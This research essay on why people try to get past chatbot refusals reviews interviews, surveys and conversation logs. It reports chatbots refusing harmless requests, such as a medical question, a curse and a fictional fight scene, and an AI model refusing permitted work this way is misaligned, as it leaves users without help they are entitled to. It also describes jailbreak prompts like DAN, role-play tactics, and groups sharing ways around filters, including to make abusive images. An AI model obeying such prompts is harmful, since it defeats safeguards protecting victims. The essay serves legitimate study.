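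Some groups had reason to avoid public forums from the start because they used jailbreaks for abuse. The Pixel Envy post *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes Emanuel Maiberg, a 404 Media journalist who had followed one group on Telegram for a couple of years. Its members trade ways around the safeguards of AI products, including image generators, and the post reports that they use these workarounds mostly to harass and abuse women. Maiberg describes nonconsensual sexual images of real people, some of them minors. Refusing such requests is plainly warranted, and this kind of abuse falls outside everyday jailbreaking. But the group shares workarounds much as hobbyists do, so an active sharing community is not in itself evidence that its members started with harmless requests.

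### What people post about filters

Users' own posts about refusals are more direct evidence of frustration. *Technically Love* (2026) sorted by topic roughly 3,300 Reddit posts about AI companions (chatbots that people treat as friends or partners). About a quarter concerned the services' rules and moderation, including 169 complaints about filters or policies and another 89 posts expressing worries about censorship or sudden changes. For comparison, 200 posts in the whole collection described a happy intimate relationship with a companion.

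Hobbyists are less likely to dominate these discussions than they were on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, because jailbreaking isn't the subject. The complaints therefore give a fairer picture of how ordinary users feel, at least on services where many people want romance or sex, but they don't show that the people complaining went on to jailbreak anything. The same part of the collection includes 123 posts about alternative platforms and 137 about missing features or moving elsewhere. Some of those users may have been leaving because of outages or prices, but switching to a service with looser rules is also an easy way to avoid a filter without a jailbreak prompt.

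## What do interviews and surveys find about why people jailbreak?

Two groups of researchers have asked people about their motives more systematically than the reporters who interviewed the makers of DAN. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 enthusiasts, who talked mainly about curiosity and fun. Grosse and Ebert surveyed ordinary users in the United Kingdom, who were as likely to say they wanted a particular piece of information as to mention curiosity or fun. Neither study lists annoyance at refusals as a motive, but the interview study mostly left out the situations in which it would arise, and survey respondents could report it only under "Other".

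### Twenty-eight enthusiasts

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release, and published the study in PLOS ONE in 2025. They started with the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. Eight participants had doctorates. Some worked for Microsoft, Google or Scale AI, but the participants also included an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part.

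The interviews averaged almost an hour. The researchers asked participants to share their screens and attack a model while describing what they were doing, and didn't explain the aims of the study until afterwards. Only two participants called the activity jailbreaking. Six called it "prompt engineering", which usually means wording requests to get better results from a model. The researchers settled on "red teaming", a term borrowed from military exercises and computer security.

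Most participants, meaning more than 14 people, did it simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one of them asked. Another described starting with an idle question about whether a model would do something, and then being "trapped for an hour or two" by trial and error. Several made a game of getting the model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, explain how to raise the dead or prescribe human flesh as a cure. People who play these games are looking for a refusal to beat, and would have to find a new target if the model simply answered.

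Many participants (between 7 and 13) also worried about the harm that language models could do. One wanted to show that Sam Altman did not have OpenAI's models under control. Another explained to an acquaintance how to attack a website that generated illustrated children's stories, and the acquaintance got it to produce pictures of decapitated people. Some participants tested models for a living, and one hoped to be hired to do it.

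Many participants mentioned social credit, the last motive in the theory, when the researchers asked directly about external rewards. One had posted ChatGPT's rewrite of the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it. The rewrite probably took no jailbreaking. For people who wanted an audience, getting past a refusal was one of several ways to make something worth sharing.

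### "Unwanted safety" and other discarded labels

The final theory names five motives: curiosity, fun, concern about harm, work and social credit. It is a grounded theory, meaning the researchers built their categories from what people said instead of starting with a hypothesis. They first attached short labels to more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts, then sorted the 265 different labels into groups and condensed them.

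Some tags in the study's full list sound much like the explanation that people jailbreak because of refusals, but none of them became a motive in the final theory. "Goal; getting around block" and "motivation; answers" are in the group for motivation. "Frustration" is in a group called "personal stuff", next to "surprise" and "mindblown". The researchers left "censorship" and "unwanted safety" uncategorised.

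The list is limited evidence because it doesn't show how many passages had each tag or what people said in them. A passage tagged "frustration" may describe annoyance at a model's nonsensical answers rather than its refusals. "Unwanted safety" is stronger evidence, since it seems to describe a safeguard that someone did not want, but a person can dislike a safeguard without jailbreaking because of it. Inie and colleagues also warn that the list is unfiltered and that they had to leave many observations out of the published account.

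The researchers deliberately avoided counting opinions because they considered an unusual participant as interesting as a typical one, so even one person who jailbroke mainly out of frustration could have been included in their theory. The theory includes no such person, which is mild evidence that there wasn't one among the 28 participants.

Some participants did disagree with the developers' rules when discussing harm. Several doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press attention, was the most harmful thing a model could produce. "I don't think we care if an AI says racist things," one said. Another accepted that inoffensive models were commercially important, for example in customer service, but was less convinced that they mattered otherwise. These objections concern what developers had chosen to prevent, and neither person is quoted as saying that a refusal had interfered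 with something he was trying to do.

The bigger difficulty is what Inie and colleagues counted as red teaming. All the participants also used language models in ordinary ways, such as learning the vocabulary of an unfamiliar subject or finding a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries, but the researchers generally left these uses out of their analysis or tagged them separately. One participant said that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, while red teaming means getting it to do something you want but its creators don't.

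The locked-out tenant doesn't fit neatly on either side of that distinction. She wants to get into her flat, and she cares about OpenAI's wishes only because they stand in her way. If she rewords her question until the chatbot helps, she has jailbroken it by Grosse and Ebert's broad definition. But Inie and colleagues' definition requires the activity to be "limit-seeking", and she has no interest in finding the model's limits. A study that defines jailbreaking as a search for limits will naturally find that curiosity about limits motivates the people who do it.

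One participant in the study, for example, wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil, a character from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax, a Marvel superhero. The model apparently declined, because he then said "okay, in that case" and asked for a story in which the two sat down in the woods and discussed their inner feelings. It ended with manly hugs. He said he "didn't get my fight scene" but found the result much more entertaining. The researchers present this as an example of fun, but it was probably also a false refusal, since a story about two fictional characters fighting is unlikely to harm anyone. Somebody who needed the fight scene for a story might have reacted differently.

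A smaller concern is that one of the three people who analysed the interviews had himself been interviewed. The other two invited him to join because he knew the social side of the subject. This may have helped them understand the interviewees, but it also gave a member of the group being studied a say in which motives counted. The researchers heard little new in the last interviews, which suggests that they had covered this circle well, but doesn't show whether people outside it would have said the same.

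### What ordinary users reported

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert recruited 3,270 adults through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. The group closely matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,166 of them used a chatbot at least once a week. From these weekly users, the researchers removed people who failed a quality check, said they didn't use chatbots after all or answered too quickly, which left a final sample of 906.

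Of the 351 people who had met a refusal, 186 had met one and 165 had met several. About two-thirds of them (231) had tried to get past a refusal, 114 once and 117 more than once. Those 231 are 28% of the 834 people who answered the question about refusals. The paper's summary also says that "a fourth" of users jailbreak, which is the same 231 people as a share of all 906.

Some of the 351 people who reported refusals may have mistaken a fault for a refusal. When asked how they had noticed, 199 said that the chatbot had shown its policy or terms of use, which is fairly clear evidence of a refusal. But 159 said that it kept failing to provide the information they wanted, and 47 mentioned an error. Either can happen because the chatbot doesn't know the answer or has broken down. People could give more than one reply, so the figures don't show how many had only met a fault.

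In Grosse and Ebert's sample, 32% of men (168 of 520) had jailbroken a chatbot, compared with 16% of women (60 of 380). People who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots also jailbroke more. But a statistical model that combined age, gender, skill and other characteristics could not predict who jailbroke, so these characteristics don't explain much of why ordinary users try it.

The 231 people who had tried jailbreaking could choose more than one reason for it. Exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries was chosen by 129 people, fun or entertainment by 121, and getting information they wanted by 120. These differences are too small to matter. Information was the most common reason among women and the least common among men, but this difference between women and men could easily be due to chance.

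The paper's figures for people with a single reason are wrong, and the mistake affects how one reads the rest. It reports that 65 people gave two reasons, 38 gave all three and 191 gave only one. Those groups add up to 294, which is more than the 231 people who had jailbroken anything. The correct number follows from the totals for the three reasons, which come to 370. Each person with two reasons is in that total twice and each person with three is in it three times, so:

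people with one reason = 370 − (2 × 65) − (3 × 38) = 126

The 126 people who gave one reason, the 65 who gave two, the 38 who gave all three and the two who wrote in other reasons add up to 231. Grosse and Ebert's count of 191 people with a single reason appears to be the 126 plus the 65, as though they had removed only the people who gave all three. The same slip explains their breakdown of those supposed single reasons into 83 for entertainment, 82 for information and 91 for boundaries, since each figure is the total for that reason minus 38.

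As a result, the paper doesn't show how many people jailbroke only to get information. The number could be anywhere from 17 to 82, depending on how the 65 people with two reasons combined them. The totals do show that 120 of the 231 ordinary users (52%) gave information as a reason, and that 109 (47%) chose only fun, boundaries or both.

### The missing answer

Respondents could choose from those three reasons or "Other". None of the options mentioned finding the refusal annoying or unjustified. Anyone who felt that way had to choose something else or type an explanation, and the survey paid 75 pence for about five minutes' work.

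Two of the 231 people did type one. The first was writing a book with a chatbot's help and had run into trouble over "a gory scene". The second was the respondent who complained that the chatbot had misread the input. Both were describing, unprompted, refusals that they thought were mistaken. Having only two such answers is weak evidence that frustration is rare, because people seldom write in an answer when a listed one will roughly do. The tenant would have ticked "to obtain desired information", however angry she had been.

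Grosse and Ebert's results depended heavily on which answers they offered. They originally listed only two reasons for jailbreaking, entertainment and information. They added the third after volunteers testing an early version of the questionnaire suggested it, and it became the most popular of all. Without that suggestion, the survey would have found that people jailbreak for fun or for information, with little sign that a reason was missing. An option such as "the refusal seemed unreasonable" might have been just as popular.

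The printed answers also mix up what people wanted with how they felt. "To obtain desired information" describes a goal that a tenant, a burglar and a bored teenager could all have. It doesn't fit the book's author well, because he wanted a piece of writing. Nor does it fit people who asked for a story, a picture or a role-play, which are common requests to chatbots. Some of these people may have chosen "fun or entertainment" because it was the closest answer available. Someone who tried again out of irritation, to see whether the chatbot would give in, could reasonably have chosen "boundaries".

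Grosse and Ebert write that jailbreaking to get information may have to do with the limits built into chatbots, poor performance or users' frustration, and that researchers have yet to work out which. They also think developers may not need to defend strictly against every case, and suggest that a less restricted experimental mode might sometimes be enough.

Only people who had met a refusal were asked whether they had tried to get past one. This gave the question context, but it left out anyone who used a jailbreak prompt from the start and never saw a refusal, so the 28% could be too low for jailbreaking in general. The survey also can't show whether meeting refusals makes people more likely to jailbreak, because it has no comparison with people who had never met one.

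The answers also don't distinguish the tenant from someone who asks for a bomb recipe to see what will happen, gets a refusal and tries again. Both count toward the two-thirds, so the figure is not the share of frustrated customers who turn to jailbreaking.

A better survey would ask people whether they thought their last refusal was fair, and would separately ask everyone, including people who had never been refused, about jailbreak prompts.

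### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who the researchers asked. Inie and colleagues sought out people already known for attacking language models. They typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and sometimes a whole day if they planned to write about it. Grosse and Ebert counted anyone who had tried jailbreaking at least once, which might mean adding a sentence to the original request.

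The enthusiasts were more interested in jailbreaking than ordinary users, but ability probably doesn't separate the two groups. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 people, in which participants with no special training managed to jailbreak language models, although those who thought they knew more about it tended to do better. An ordinary user who wants to get past a refusal therefore has a fair chance of succeeding.

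The dates also help explain why information features so much more in the survey than in the interviews. In December 2022 ChatGPT was a novelty, and trying to break it was one of the obvious things to do with it. By the summer of 2024 many people had been using chatbots for more than a year. Grosse and Ebert found that looking for information was the main reason people used chatbots in their free time and one of the two main reasons at work. If people mostly want information from a chatbot, that is also what they will mostly miss when it refuses.

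Some of the remaining differences come from how the researchers collected answers. Work, social credit and concern about harm are missing from the survey because it didn't offer them as options. It seems unlikely that many weekly ChatGPT users jailbreak it to protect the public, but the survey can't rule this out. Getting information is missing from the theory as a motive at least partly because the researchers left out practical uses.

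Both studies found that some people jailbreak out of curiosity or for fun. This finding is fairly solid, since experts gave these reasons in long, open interviews and ordinary users ticked them in a survey. An account of everyday jailbreaking based only on frustration would be wrong about roughly half the people in the survey. For the other half, the survey shows only that they wanted something specific that a chatbot had withheld, which is a weaker claim than the one usually made. Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether these people were annoyed or whether the chatbot should have withheld it.

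### Studies since 2024

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked ordinary users who jailbreak those questions. But several newer studies look closely at how people react to refusals, and one goes a little beyond those reactions.

For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals in August 2025. They later interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals at length. Thirteen of the 32 users had met a refusal, which is close to the proportion in the British survey. However, the group is very small, and the researchers also counted as refusals replies that steered the conversation elsewhere without openly declining.

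One user mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, though he could have had a couple in his youth. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew that doctors existed. The chatbot told another user, who was thinking about the ritual use of a prayer, that it could not break curses for her, which she had not asked it to do. Both replies are close to textbook false refusals, and they plainly upset the users.

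Yet the paper doesn't report any users jailbreaking a chatbot after being refused. Two came to accept the refusals, one reasoning that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe". The woman with the prayer switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which gave her some guidance, though not as deep as she wanted. The man with the drink distinguished himself from people who try to manipulate chatbots, saying that most users "aren't trying to prompt engineer it. They're trying to get help."

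Six interviews are too few to show that annoyed users rarely jailbreak, and Tang and colleagues did not set out to study that question. They note that developers have given little thought to how a chatbot should respond when a user pushes back or persists after a refusal, which suggests that some users do. Mental health may also be an unusual case. Several of these people thought of the chatbot as a friend, or at least as being on their side, and were hurt when it suddenly sounded like a company. A jailbreak prompt might get them an answer, but it would do little to repair that hurt. Still, the interviews are a reason not to assume that anger leads to jailbreaking, because these people had good reason to be angry and described resigning themselves to the refusal or turning to a rival product.

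*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared people's reactions to different kinds of reply. Flat refusals consistently drew the most negative reactions, and partial compliance drew the least negative. The kind of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgements, while the intent of the user making the request accounted for only 0.04%. This suggests that warranted refusals annoy people too, so annoyance is not a reliable sign that a refusal was mistaken. Adding "the refusal annoyed me" to Grosse and Ebert's list would have filled an obvious gap, but it would not have shown how many of the refusals were mistakes.

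Other people have reasons that neither of the main studies covers. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Many wanted intimacy, which for some meant explicit sexual stories and for others meant affection they had never had, "like being loved or taken care of by a significant other", as one put it. Some had little trouble getting sexual scenes past the service's filters and shared screenshots of the results.

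These users wanted the story or the relationship itself. Inie and colleagues would probably have excluded much of this as casual use. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, a person who wanted to be loved by a fictional husband would have had to describe that motive as entertainment, information or exploring boundaries. Filters that block sexual scenes between adults usually produce disputed refusals, so making a chatbot better at recognising harmless requests would help these users little unless the company also changed its rules.

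## What are people asking for when they try to get past a refusal?

Conversation logs record what people typed, including requests for stories and role-play, which Grosse and Ebert's list of reasons left out. In the large public collections, most of the requests that researchers count as jailbreak attempts are sexual, and far fewer are violent. But researchers usually find these attempts by looking for sexual, hateful or violent language, so they can miss a request like the locked-out tenant's, which contains none.

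### When any sexual request counts as a jailbreak

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023 on the research team's free website, which required no registration. OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 54,427 of the conversations, about 5%. Of those, 62% contained sexual content, 39% harassment, 17% violence, 7% hate and 2% self-harm, with some conversations counted in more than one category.

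To compare models, the researchers called a conversation a jailbreak attempt if the tool flagged anything the user wrote, and a success if it flagged anything the model wrote. Someone who asked for an erotic story therefore counted as attempting a jailbreak even if the model wrote it straight away.

| Model | "Attempts" | "Successes" | Share of successes that were sexual | Share of successes that were violent |
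|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 15,925 | 13,463 | 81% | 12% |
| Vicuna-33B | 7,083 | 6,721 | 93% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 368 | 109 | 71% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 | 94 | 78% | 19% |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 18 | 67% | 33% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 831 | 53 | 34% | 4% |

Vicuna, an open model without safety training, was the default on the site and had by far the most conversations. It seldom refused, so most of the users counted as jailbreaking it probably asked directly, without trying to get past a refusal. The other four models are a better guide to what jailbreakers want because their developers had trained them to refuse. Together they wrote flagged text in 274 conversations, of which 180 (66%) were sexual and 39 (14%) violent. These figures cover only requests that got through, so if the models refused sexual requests more readily than other requests, the sexual share of all attempts was higher.

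The largest analysis of such logs has a similar problem. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, pooled 2.2 million conversations from six datasets, about nine-tenths of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M and the later WildChat. They define jailbreaking by its result, whatever the user intended, because intent is hard to measure. In practice, they counted a conversation as an attempt if the user's messages scored above 0.5 on an automated toxicity measure, and as a success if the replies did too. They found 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks, together about 5% of the total, but did not break these down by subject.

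The attempts looked almost the same as ordinary conversations on 12 measures of complexity, including length and variety of vocabulary, though the successful ones tended to be slightly longer. Creo and colleagues conclude that the limits of human ingenuity keep jailbreaks simple. But the result may have a simpler explanation in how they define an attempt. If many of the "attempts" are plain requests for erotica, or insults aimed at the chatbot, there is no reason to expect them to be elaborate. The definition probably also misses some elaborate attempts, since a burglar who asked politely for help with a lock would probably count as a normal user even if he had a cunning cover story.

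### The prompts people copied

Pasting in a known jailbreak prompt is better evidence of intent, since hardly anyone does it by accident. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) let people use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free, without an account, if they agreed to have their conversations published. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. A moderation tool flagged 6% of users' messages, and 88.5% of the flagged messages were sexual.

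Many of the jailbreak prompts in these conversations were exact copies of ones circulating online. The seven most common appeared 9,845 times in total. Three prompts whose names refer openly to erotica made up 66% of those uses, and DAN made up 24%.

Sexual requests dominate the record partly because the people who make them do so repeatedly. The most-used erotic prompt had only 211 users, who averaged more than 18 uses each. DAN had 531 users, more than any other prompt, but they averaged about four uses each. The three erotic prompts had at most 593 users in total, and fewer if some people tried more than one.

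It is harder to tell what DAN's users wanted. Zhao and colleagues counted a prompt as successful when a toxicity classifier flagged the reply. By that measure, DAN worked 16% of the time, while each of the three erotic prompts worked more than 60%. DAN may have stopped working by then. But if someone had used DAN to ask for legal advice, a good answer would also have counted as a failure, because it wouldn't have set off the classifier.

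We can't tell from Shen and colleagues' collection what people are asking for, because most jailbreak prompts contain no request. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used that collection and another to test software that detects jailbreaks, and had to add harmful requests to the prompts that lacked one.

### Mostly stories

The sexual requests in WildChat seem to be largely for fiction. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat's first release and found that over a third involved fiction, including role-play and invented worlds. Users were especially drawn to fan fiction and erotica. A few very active users dominated, and some asked for variations on the same story for months.

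Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, used a language model to find requests for stories in a later version of WildChat, which had grown to 4.8 million conversations. The model found 275,635, or 10.8% of the English prompts they examined. A second model labelled 43.5% of these requests as explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat as a whole. When the researchers checked 100 prompts by hand, about nine in ten of the "explicit" labels were right, though the label also covers crude humour about the body.

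If both percentages refer to the same set of prompts, they give a rough estimate of how much of the explicit material was fiction:

explicit stories as a share of all prompts = 43.5% × 10.8% ≈ 4.7%

That is a little over half of the 8.5% that were explicit in any way.

Other estimates of how much of WildChat is sexual vary with the definition. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study of the web data used to train AI, puts sexual role-play at 12% of interactions. VICE reported that the Washington Post found 7% of conversations were attempts to get sexual content. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *What do people really ask chatbots?* that the newspaper sorted a random sample of 458 queries, so 7% would be about 32 queries. By any of these estimates, sexual requests are a small part of WildChat, but they make up most of what the moderation tool flagged.

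None of these studies gives a comparable figure for violent fiction. The 17% of flagged LMSYS conversations that contained violence could include threats and questions about weapons as well as battle scenes. Sexual fiction is plainly a large part of these collections, but violent fiction is probably a much smaller part. The evidence therefore only partly supports the common expectation that everyday jailbreaking is mostly about sexual and violent fiction.

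### What refused users typed next

Most of these figures include people whom no chatbot had refused. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead studied how users responded to refusals. Kireyev selected conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and the larger WildChat whose first message had at least a slight sign of risky content, then had a language model label what users wrote next. The analysis covered 3,046 follow-ups to a refusal and, for comparison, 2,000 follow-ups to an answer.

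Excluding blank messages, 58% of follow-ups to a refusal repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics such as manipulation, threats or asking the model to play a character, compared with 6.5% of follow-ups to an answer. Under Grosse and Ebert's broad definition, both repeating the request and using these tactics would count as jailbreaking, so nearly four in five follow-ups to a refusal were attempts to get past it.

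This doesn't mean that four in five refused users try again, because many stop writing. To measure how many a refusal drives away, Kireyev relied on the fact that models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. The effect of refusing is then:

effect = (share of refused users who wrote again) − (estimated share who would have written again if the model had answered)

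For about half of the models with enough data, the effect was a loss of 3 to 17 percentage points. For the rest, it was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Two people sent Vicuna the same request for a gangster's speech that was "a little more violent". The model refused one of them, who left, and answered the other, who continued.

Some of those who seemed to leave may only have opened a new chat. Deshmukh and colleagues looked at how people reworded their story prompts and found that 94% of the new versions were in a different conversation from the old ones. They did not count follow-up instructions within a conversation, such as a request to make the story about a cat, so the true share of revisions made in a different conversation is lower. Still, in Kireyev's data, a novelist who starts a new chat after a refusal would look the same as one who gave up.

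The gap between 20% and 6.5% also doesn't isolate the effect of refusals on people's behavior. People who were already testing the model's limits probably met more refusals and used more jailbreak tactics, and some may have opened with a jailbreak prompt. Kireyev also counts replies in which a model says it lacks the ability to do something as refusals, and repeating a request after such a reply isn't jailbreaking.

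Refusals are fairly rare in these logs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) estimates that they make up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. The same study found refusals about equally common among replies that users praised and replies they complained about. This seems to contradict Kireyev, who found complaints eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer, but the study may have included too few refusals to show a difference. Even a sample of a thousand replies for each kind of feedback would have contained only about 25 refusals in LMSYS-Chat-1M and fewer than ten in WildChat.

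### A Korean companion and Character.AI

People who post their own conversations sometimes reveal more about their aims, if only in the post's title. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built the 609 test prompts in *RICoTA* from screenshots that users posted on a Korean forum devoted to Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a female university student. Luda became popular in early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. For an earlier study, three Korean speakers had labelled the user's purpose in each conversation.

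| Purpose of the conversation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No test, just casual talk | 300 | 49% |
| Technical test | 109 | 18% |
| Raising social controversies to see the reaction | 70 | 11% |
| Treating Luda as a dating game, or "taming" it | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Extracting personal information | 20 | 3% |

"Taming" means training the chatbot to respond as the user likes. Choi and colleagues describe both taming and harassment in sexual terms. If that description fits most of the conversations in these two categories, 110 of the 309 tests (36%) were sexual, almost exactly as many as were technical. Curiosity about how the chatbot worked would then be about as common as sexual interest. That fits the survey and interviews better than the toxicity counts do.

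The comparison with later jailbreaking is loose, though. The labels do not show whether Luda refused anything, and the company suspended the service partly because Luda joined in users' hate speech too readily. The forum was also a fan community, and people tend to post conversations they think others will enjoy.

The three labellers agreed only moderately about purpose, even though they could read the whole conversation. GPT-4 matched their labels in 38% of cases and often labelled as a test what they had labelled as casual talk. Kireyev used a much newer model for a different task, so that model's error rate may be far lower, but these results are a reason for caution about any count of jailbreak attempts that relies on a model to classify intent.

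Users clearly ran into filters on Character.AI. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* draws on 2,078 Reddit posts and the descriptions users wrote for 2,468 characters. Among the 1,468 most popular characters, 63% of the descriptions set up an intimate relationship with the user and 22% involved violence. In a random sample of 1,000 characters, the figures were 51% and 12%. The descriptions show what creators intended, which may differ from what people later wrote or what the filters blocked.

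The Reddit posts come closer to linking frustration with jailbreaking. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much. Some users asked the forum how to get round the filters, and others answered with methods they had tried. One user complained that the filters had begun to block "super mild behavior like cuddling or kissing". These people wanted a particular scene, were blocked by a filter and looked for a way past it, which is much what we would expect if frustration motivates jailbreaking.

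The study gives no count of the users who did this, so it can't show how common the sequence is. About 40% of the posts came from a search for people discussing "addiction" to the service, so heavy users make up an unusually large share of the sample.

### Why most of these refusals are disputed

When a model refuses to write an erotic story for adults, it is usually following its developer's rules. A model that applied the same rules more accurately would refuse these requests more reliably, so OpenAI's plan to allow adult content would help the users who make them more than better accuracy would.

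Some refusals are mistakes that a more accurate filter would prevent, as when a service allows romance but its filter can't tell a kiss from a sex scene. Others are warranted, such as refusals of sexual material about children or about real people who have not agreed to it. The label "sexual" in the LMSYS and WildChat figures doesn't separate these from stories about fictional adults, so the share of disputed refusals must be somewhat lower than the share of sexual requests. Character.AI had another reason for strict filters. Many of its users were minors until it announced in October 2025 that it would bar them, so a refusal that an adult found absurd may have been sensible for a 15-year-old.

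Violent fiction is more likely to produce false refusals. Vicuna both refused and answered the request for a gangster's speech, so it can't have been following a firm rule. The survey respondent whose chatbot objected to "a gory scene" may have met a similar inconsistency. More accurate refusals would help writers like these, but people who want sexual content seem to far outnumber them in the public logs.

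### Free chatbots and private ones

Public collections probably exaggerate that imbalance. The services behind LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat were free and didn't require an account. People who want explicit stories have more reason to use such a service than people writing cover letters, because they may not want their requests tied to an email address. Free access to GPT-4, which normally cost money, will also have attracted hobbyists. Kireyev describes the users of both services as skewed towards enthusiasts and testers.

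The little that companies have published about their own users suggests the same thing. *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's system for analysing conversations without exposing individual users, found large differences between traffic on Claude.ai and the two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M had a larger proportion of prompts designed to test what models could and would do, including a large group asking for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. WildChat had an unusual number of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

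According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT's most searched* (2025), OpenAI found that only 0.4% of ChatGPT conversations were games or role-play, including those that treated the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend". The Bunbury Herald's version of the story says the company used chat logs from 1.5 million users between May 2024 and June 2025. The 0.4% figure isn't directly comparable with WildChat's, because OpenAI may have counted a request for an erotic short story as writing. It may also be low because ChatGPT's rules barred most erotica during that period, which gave people who wanted it a reason to go elsewhere. Still, the gap between 0.4% and the 12% that *Consent in Crisis* found in WildChat is too wide for definitions alone to explain easily.

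Ordinary requests for information may therefore account for a larger share of jailbreaking on private services than on public ones. That would fit Grosse and Ebert's survey, in which about half of the jailbreakers gave information as a reason. Checking this would require the providers' own logs, and Piet and colleagues point out that outside researchers can't use them because of privacy restrictions. Even with those logs, researchers could not tell whether a person who tried to get past a refusal was annoyed, curious or in a hurry, or whether another company's chatbot had already refused the same request.

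## How does a refusal turn into a wish to get around it?

Conversation logs show that many people try again after a refusal, but they don't show why. At least three explanations are plausible, and each would lead us to expect people to start and stop jailbreaking a chatbot under different conditions.

The simplest explanation is need. The locked-out tenant rewords her question because she still can't get into her flat, and she will stop as soon as the chatbot, a search engine or a neighbour gives her the answer. If need is the cause, the tone of the refusal should hardly matter, a partial answer should satisfy her if it includes the part she needs, and she should try hardest when she has nowhere else to ask.

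Another possibility is reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that feels lost. The refusal itself then creates or strengthens the wish to get around it. The tenant may still want to make the chatbot answer after the neighbour has let her in, just because it turned her down. If so, a bossy refusal should provoke more jailbreaking than a gentle one, and people who feel in control should jailbreak less.

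A refusal can also make users lose respect for the rule behind it. The tenant knows that opening her own door is legal, so a reply calling it illegal looks arbitrary and perhaps insulting. She may decide that the chatbot's rules are silly and ignore the next refusal, even if that one is warranted. If lost respect is the cause, giving a convincing reason for a refusal should prevent jailbreaking, and a mistaken refusal on one subject should lead to jailbreaking on others. This would be the most serious of the three causes for developers, because mistaken refusals would make users more likely to ignore the important ones.

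### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in a 1966 book. According to the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, its central idea is that people want autonomy and try to restore a freedom when they sense a threat to it. The theory concerns freedoms that people believe they already have, so someone whose chatbot wrote romantic scenes until last week's update should react more strongly to a refusal than a newcomer who never expected it to write them.

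Pliny the Prompter, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, described reactance well in a 2024 interview. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," Pliny told VentureBeat, adding that it was a sure way to "light a fire in my belly". OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 one morning that May, and Pliny posted a jailbreak prompt for it at 2:29 the same afternoon. That left little time to become frustrated with the new model, so the existence of restrictions was probably enough to provoke Pliny.

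Pliny had other motives too. In the same answer, Pliny describes each new jailbreak as a "personal victory" over the researchers on the other side and mentions practical benefits such as songs and medical or financial analysis. Some of this sounds more like Alex Albert's enjoyment of a game than reactance, which should fade once there is nothing left to resist.

Experiments with chatbots support part of the theory. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to do something unwise, such as order a burger and fries, and to tell a chatbot about it. The chatbot bluntly told some of them not to eat the burger and to eat fruit and vegetables instead, and gave others a polite suggestion. The blunt reply provoked more reactance and left people less willing to follow the advice. The polite reply made them less angry, but they found it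 dull.

Unlike someone who has been refused, someone who dislikes the advice can still eat the burger. Calming people down may also do little to stop them asking again. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Johnson and colleagues on refusing a friend's request, in which softer wording seemed more polite but did not necessarily deter people from repeating the request. They also cite work by Carpenter and Pascual, who found that people felt less threatened by a direct request, and complied more, if it ended with a reminder that they were free to say no. A chatbot can't sensibly tell people they are free to ignore its refusal, but it could tell them where else to look.

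Reactance is hard to separate from lost authority because an unjustified demand can cause both. *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats that change their own settings, reviews some evidence that illegitimate requests provoke a stronger immediate reaction than legitimate ones. It also describes an experiment with a voice-controlled television, where people showed less reactance to an error when they could see that the television had misheard them. People might likewise show less reactance to a refusal if they could see how the chatbot had misread their question.

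In another experiment, however, people who received an explanation of what an AI system was doing had almost the same reactance scores as people who did not (*Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*). The kind of system mattered more. Filters on social media provoked more reactance than average and navigation advice less, perhaps because people want directions and seldom ask for a filter.

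### The form of the reply

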